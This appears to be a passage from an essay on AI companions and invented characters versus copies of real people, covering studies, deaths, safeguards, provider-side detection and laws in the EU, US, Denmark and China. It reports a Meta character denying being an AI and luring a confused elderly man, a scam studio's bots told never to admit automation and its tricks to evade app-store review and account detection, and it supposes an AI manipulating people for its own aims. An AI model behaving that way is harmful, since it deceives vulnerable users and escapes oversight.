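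Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the study, though about three in ten participants had dropped out by then.

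Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that when they didn't have it, they asked friends or colleagues for help. An AI can apparently displace a little human contact without having any emotional role. The study hardly tested AI companions, so the result is weak evidence against them.

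*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app with a huge range of invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged with the characters at the start tended to stay that way, and those who were still heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people, which statistically accounted for most of the difference in well-being.

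This fits the idea that companions displace human relationships. But the same survey measured time spent with people and the chatbot use and well-being that supposedly followed. Someone who becomes depressed may stop going out and then talk to a chatbot because it's available. A year-long trial could separate the two explanations, but the randomised companion studies have so far lasted only weeks.

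### From copies to invented companions

Replika grew out of a chatbot that imitated a dead man. After a car killed Roman Mazurenko in Moscow in November 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran a chatbot company, used his text messages to build a bot that wrote like him. Her company launched Replika in 2017, at first with the idea that the app would copy its users by learning to talk like them. Replika instead became known for invented friends and partners, whose names and looks users choose.

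This fits the argument for inventing characters, since few people had known Mazurenko. But Replika was a new product, not a gradual alteration of the old bot, and its popularity doesn't show that users would have rejected copies of real people.

Meta's character Billie changed in a similar way. In 2023 Meta released a set of AI characters with celebrities' faces, including Billie, a supportive older sister with the face of the model Kendall Jenner. Her name and personality were invented, so she was never a full copy of Jenner. Less than a year later Meta dropped the celebrity characters but kept a version called "Big sis Billie" with a picture of a different dark-haired woman. Meta could evidently keep the character without Jenner's face, though its decision may have had more to do with money or publicity than with which version people preferred.

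### Deaths and lawsuits

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, left home to visit Big sis Billie in New York. He had survived a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In August, Reuters reported that Billie had flirted with him in messages, assured him that she was real and given him an address. On his way to the train he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

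The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie then denied being an AI. A notice is unlikely to help a confused person much if the character he trusts tells him the opposite. A man in his condition might have wandered off and fallen on another evening, so the case doesn't prove that he would have lived without Billie. But the messages do explain why he was going to New York on the evening he fell.

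Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, mostly with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The app displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up, and he reportedly understood that the character wasn't real. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the product had made him dependent and contributed to his death.

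In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her suit and others by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month. Because of the settlements, no jury will decide whether the conversations caused the harm in the families' cases. Chat records can show what a character wrote to a boy in distress, but not whether he was talking to it because he was already unhappy, or what he would have done without it.

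Researchers can't easily answer that with trials either. The participants are mostly adults who use a chatbot for a few minutes a day, and Kirk's team monitored people's welfare throughout. Even without those precautions, if a companion seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 people would have about a 2% chance of including even one case, while an app with 20 million users would have about 200 cases.

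## How safeguards and laws treat copies and inventions

The checks most people know about protect them less against invented characters than against copies of real people. Deborah Del Mastro could have exposed the fake kidnapping by calling her daughter, but the widow who sent money to an invented woman on an oil rig had no real person to call. Several other safeguards don't depend on a real original.

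### Checks that need an original

Calling the real person is the simplest way to test a copy. With an invented character, the only number to call is one the character gave out. Alex set up a special telephone line for Joan, so a working number is weak evidence that the character is real.

A family codeword has the same limitation, because the target has no earlier, genuine relationship with an invented character in which to agree on one. An invented partner could also suggest a codeword and would then pass the test every time.

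Reverse image search works better, because many invented characters use real photographs. It led Maria to the Brazilian model whose face "Dan" used, but by then she had been paying for well over a year. An AI-generated face may have no earlier copy to find, and a search that finds nothing could reassure a target who has heard that scammers steal pictures.

People who discover that someone is imitating them can complain to the platform. Hunter Bigham's case suggests that this achieves little, since scammers have kept using his photographs for more than eight years. If a face is wholly generated, there is no imitated person to complain.

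All four checks therefore work better against copies than against inventions, but only when the target can reach the person being copied. A fan who believes she is dating Jon Bon Jovi can't call him and has never agreed on a codeword with him. A reverse image search on his pictures will lead her to pages about Jon Bon Jovi, which fits the scammer's story.

### Checks that work for both

A text program can't easily pass a live video call, whether it poses as a real person or an invented one. The studio behind GTG-15001 had to pay people to take such calls. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers sometimes used deepfake software or a stand-in for the occasional call. Live video makes a scam more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Meeting in person is a stronger test, because software can't attend, but it shows only that the person exists, so Daejon Love, who allegedly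 played his own invented footballer, could have passed it.

Dating services can also check their members. In 2025 Tinder began requiring new users in some places to record a video selfie, which software compares with their profile pictures. Tinder reported that its members came across 60% fewer "bad actors" and made 40% fewer reports about them. The company was measuring its own product, and some of the scammers presumably moved to other apps. But the check should catch a stolen photograph and a generated face equally well, since neither matches the person holding the phone. It doesn't verify that person's name, job or claim to be widowed.

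Checks on identity documents are easier to get around. Workers in the scam compounds registered accounts with bought identities, and Gressel and colleagues report that a profile cost $70 to $100. The average loss in the FTC's romance scam reports, about $21,000, would buy more than 200 profiles. Checking members doesn't help if the app's owner runs the fake profiles, as in GTG-15001.

Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks delay a payment for up to three extra days if they have good reason to suspect fraud, and a bank can do this without knowing whether the customer's new partner exists. A delay probably works best against a copy of a real person, because three days gives a parent plenty of time to find out that a supposedly kidnapped daughter is safe. Someone who has loved an invented engineer for six months will probably still love him when the delay ends.

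Romance baiters also make the bank's warning harder to believe. Their false investment platforms often let victims withdraw small sums early on, so a customer whose bank calls the platform a fraud may already have got money out of it. Singapore has a harsher remedy for customers who won't listen. Since July 2025, police there have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer. The first restriction can last up to 30 days. This could stop someone like Jean, who knew about the deception and still paid, but it also lets the police keep adults from spending their own money.

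### What a model provider can see

The company that runs a language model can read what an invented character writes, but a scam may look just like ordinary role-play. An instruction to play a warm widow called Anna, who never admits to being a program, could come from a novelist, a companion app or a fraudster. The text doesn't show whether the person chatting with Anna knows that she is a program, or what he thinks he is paying for.

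Gressel and colleagues give this as the main reason the filters they tested missed every romance-baiting conversation, and the same problem hid the fraud in GTG-15001.

The studio's other activity was more revealing because it tried to deceive app stores, which a novelist has no reason to do. Anthropic found developer documents describing a component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. The studio also gave parts of the code different names in more than 20 versions of the app so that the stores wouldn't connect them.

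Automatic detection is also more reliable when it uses many conversations from the same account. In the Inverse Turing Bench experiments, the detector GPTZero classified single conversations correctly 77% of the time. Suppose a dating service has 1,000 accounts, 50 of them run by machines, and the detector is wrong equally often about machines and people. If it classifies one conversation from each account, it will catch about 38 machines and wrongly flag nearly 220 people. If it classifies 21 conversations from each account and the majority result decides, it will catch almost all 50 machines and wrongly flag about three people.

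The second calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the detector's errors are independent. If the detector misses a writing style once, it will often miss it again. Still, more conversations should help, and operators of invented characters tend to produce a lot of them. Someone who copies one woman's daughter for a single phone call leaves much less to analyse. Operators can use invented characters on thousands of people, which is their main attraction but also makes them easier to detect.

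Operators can respond by spreading their work across accounts. The studio reached Claude through resellers and used many throwaway accounts. Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often stops such accounts, because most are connected to Chinese proxy networks. A similar studio with an ordinary account in a permitted country would stand out less.

Scam workers also move promising targets to encrypted apps early, where the original platform can't see the conversation. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, no model provider monitors how they use it.

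### Laws that protect the person copied

Laws on likeness and voice are based on the rights of the person copied. In the United States, the NO FAKES bill would let everyone control digital replicas of their own voice and appearance. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, writes that people and companies would be liable for producing or distributing a replica without consent. On 18 June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously sent the bill to the full Senate.

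*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents the bill partly as a defence against scammers. The bill might deter some scammers from copying real people, but they could avoid it altogether by using an invented face.

The United States already has a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, from a Swedish law firm, explains that the act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report from a victim who didn't consent to their publication. The act doesn't cover an ordinary dating profile that uses a stolen face.

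Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a broader bill on 8 October 2026. It would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people's appearance or voice without their consent, and one of its main aims is to make platforms remove them quickly. Stampe hopes the law will take effect at the new year, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The EU advice service IP Helpdesk (2026) reported that the government had earlier planned for it to take effect on 1 July 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that Cyprus adopted a similar right in March 2026.

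The Danish government's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* counts something as an imitation only if people are likely to confuse it with a particular real person, so a wholly invented woman on an oil rig wouldn't qualify. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, so it could apply to a griefbot with a dead man's face or voice if someone made the bot public.

The same draft would do little for someone targeted with a copy, because it applies only to imitations made available to the public. A cloned scream in a phone call to one mother probably isn't public. Under Danish criminal law, people who use someone else's name and picture to impersonate them can be fined or imprisoned for up to six months. But this law also applies only when the person impersonated is real.

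### Laws that protect the user

A duty to disclose that something is artificial protects the person who encounters it, so it can cover copies and inventions equally. The most important example is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a way software can detect, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must label them.

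The AI Act uses the word "deepfake" for more than copies of real people. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, explains that under the draft guidelines a realistic picture of an invented person counts because it resembles someone who could exist. The European Commission published the final version, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), on 20 July. Another firm, Reed Smith, reports that the Commission kept its broad interpretation and that deepfakes must be labelled even if nobody means to deceive. The guidelines aren't binding, as Stephenson Harwood points out, so a court could still take a narrower view.

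On paper, EU law protects people from invented faces in much the same way as from copied ones, but it is harder to enforce against fraudsters. According to Paul, Weiss, the obligations apply to AI systems rather than the underlying models, so they cover companies that build apps on somebody else's model. If GTG-15001 had targeted Europeans, the duty to disclose the chatbots would have fallen on the studio that had instructed them never to reveal they were automated. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), but they will deter Meta more than a studio that can close and reopen under another name.

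Marking pictures when software generates them is more promising, because it doesn't rely on the scammer's honesty. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so it is too early to judge the results. But the operators of the dating network Graphika found posted some pictures even though they had a visible watermark. Scammers can also crop out a visible mark or use software that doesn't add one.

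An AI label reduced closeness in Kleinert's experiment but increased persuasion in Tomaino's, so labels may be more useful against false romance than against political persuasion.

Two US states have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's has been in force since November 2025. It requires companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Companies must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a suicide procedure too. Under the California law, companies must disclose that a character is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

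Notices would have done little to help Sewell Setzer, who reportedly understood that his character wasn't real, though the suicide procedures address a danger he faced. Thongbue Wongbandue had a notice in his chat, but Big sis Billie contradicted it. The EU's draft guidelines ruled out notices that appear only in the terms and conditions and encouraged permanent badges and repeated reminders, according to Mondaq, a legal publisher. More visible notices would help some users, but companies also have to stop their characters from contradicting them.

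China's rules deal more directly with the relationship itself. A December 2025 draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) reports that the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and hold providers liable for breaking them. The rules cover services that imitate human personality in sustained emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins says that providers must carry out a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

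Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that these rules apply to services offered to the public in China. The studio in GTG-15001 was based in China but targeted Americans, so the rules apparently would not have covered it.

### What fraud law leaves out

Ordinary fraud law covers schemes that use invented people. American prosecutors did not have to find a real Vanessa to convict Donald Lowry, because his crime was lying to get money. They could have charged him in the same way for imitating real women.

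But Joan took no money, and covertly changing someone's vote doesn't take money from them either. According to the Danish draft, identity theft can also be fraud in Denmark if the offender intends to make an unjustified financial gain. A company that openly sells an artificial girlfriend through a companion app usually hasn't told the lie that fraud requires, even if a user becomes dependent on her. If an AI system manipulated people for an aim of its own, there might be no person who intended the fraud.

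The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Article 5 bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is likely to. The ban applies even if the AI copies no real person and nobody seeks financial gain. It also covers systems that have this effect without being intended to, although someone would still have to prove the manipulation and the harm.

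The following table applies these rules to three of the situations described so far.

| Rule | Cloned daughter in a phone call | Invented partner in a romance scam | Companion app character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish draft on imitations | Probably not, because the call isn't public | No, if the face and voice are invented | Only if it publicly imitates a real person |
| US NO FAKES bill | Probably, but the right would belong to the daughter | No, if the face and voice are invented | Only if it imitates a real person |
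| EU Article 50 | Yes, the caller must label the voice | Yes, if AI makes the pictures or writes the messages | Yes, unless it is obviously AI |
| California and New York companion laws | No | Possibly, if a chatbot writes the messages | Yes |
| Fraud law | Yes | Yes | Only if someone lies to get money |

Fraud law covers both scams, but mostly after the victim has lost money, and a conviction requires finding the criminal. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance baiting. A law that gets a profile removed or a payment stopped would help most targets more than one that threatens prison.

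### Objections to identity checks

Requiring every account to belong to a verified person would remove many invented characters, but it would also end the anonymity of a woman hiding from a violent husband, or of a gay man who doesn't want his neighbours to find him on a dating site. Schliesser's worry about a surveillance society applies here, because a system that can verify everyone's identity can also track which sites they visit.

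This problem is worse with companion apps, because people tell them things they wouldn't tell a friend. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists a user identification requirement among China's new rules. The company may then be able to identify a user who confides an illness or an unpopular opinion to a character. Looking for fraud across many conversations also intrudes on privacy, because the model provider has to keep and examine private chats, most of them innocent.

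Identity checks can also help the people they are meant to stop. In July 2025 hackers obtained about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that women had sent to Tea, a dating safety app, to verify themselves. Such pictures are useful for copying someone, and scam compounds already buy identities to open accounts. A service could reduce the danger by confirming that a member is a real person and then deleting the evidence. This would preserve more privacy than requiring members to use their real names publicly, though they would have to trust the service to delete what they sent.

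### Objections to limits on characters

Adults who know that a companion is artificial can reasonably say that the relationship is their own business. The randomised trials so far offer some support for this view, since they found little average effect on adults' social lives over a few weeks. Strict limits could also hurt people who are already attached, as Replika's removal of erotic roleplay did. A law that made every character colder would affect far more of them.

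This argument is stronger against banning affectionate characters than against regulating how companies use them. A rule against characters that grab the user's arm when she says goodbye would take very little away from adults. The wellness app Flourish already operates without such tactics.

Rules on copies raise a different worry about free expression, because satire often needs a recognisable target. In the Senate committee, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns about the NO FAKES bill, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The Danish bill would allow satire, parody and political criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, as Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) explains. The Danish organisation Justitia has raised the concern that Danish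 law doesn't clearly define "misinformation", according to a parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*.

Stampe admits the line will be hard to draw and says the courts will have to draw it. Somebody once turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She said seeing it was deeply intrusive, even if the video ended with a note that it was satire.

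The case for restricting an invented character depends on its effect on the audience, because the character doesn't attribute words to a real person. Article 50 lets people who use deepfakes in an evidently fictional work disclose them in a way that doesn't spoil the work. California exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game. China's limits on content for minors are broader. They cover anything that could "trigger extreme emotional responses", according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). That could protect a child from a character who threatens to die if the child logs off, but it might also rule out sad stories, such as one in which a dog dies.
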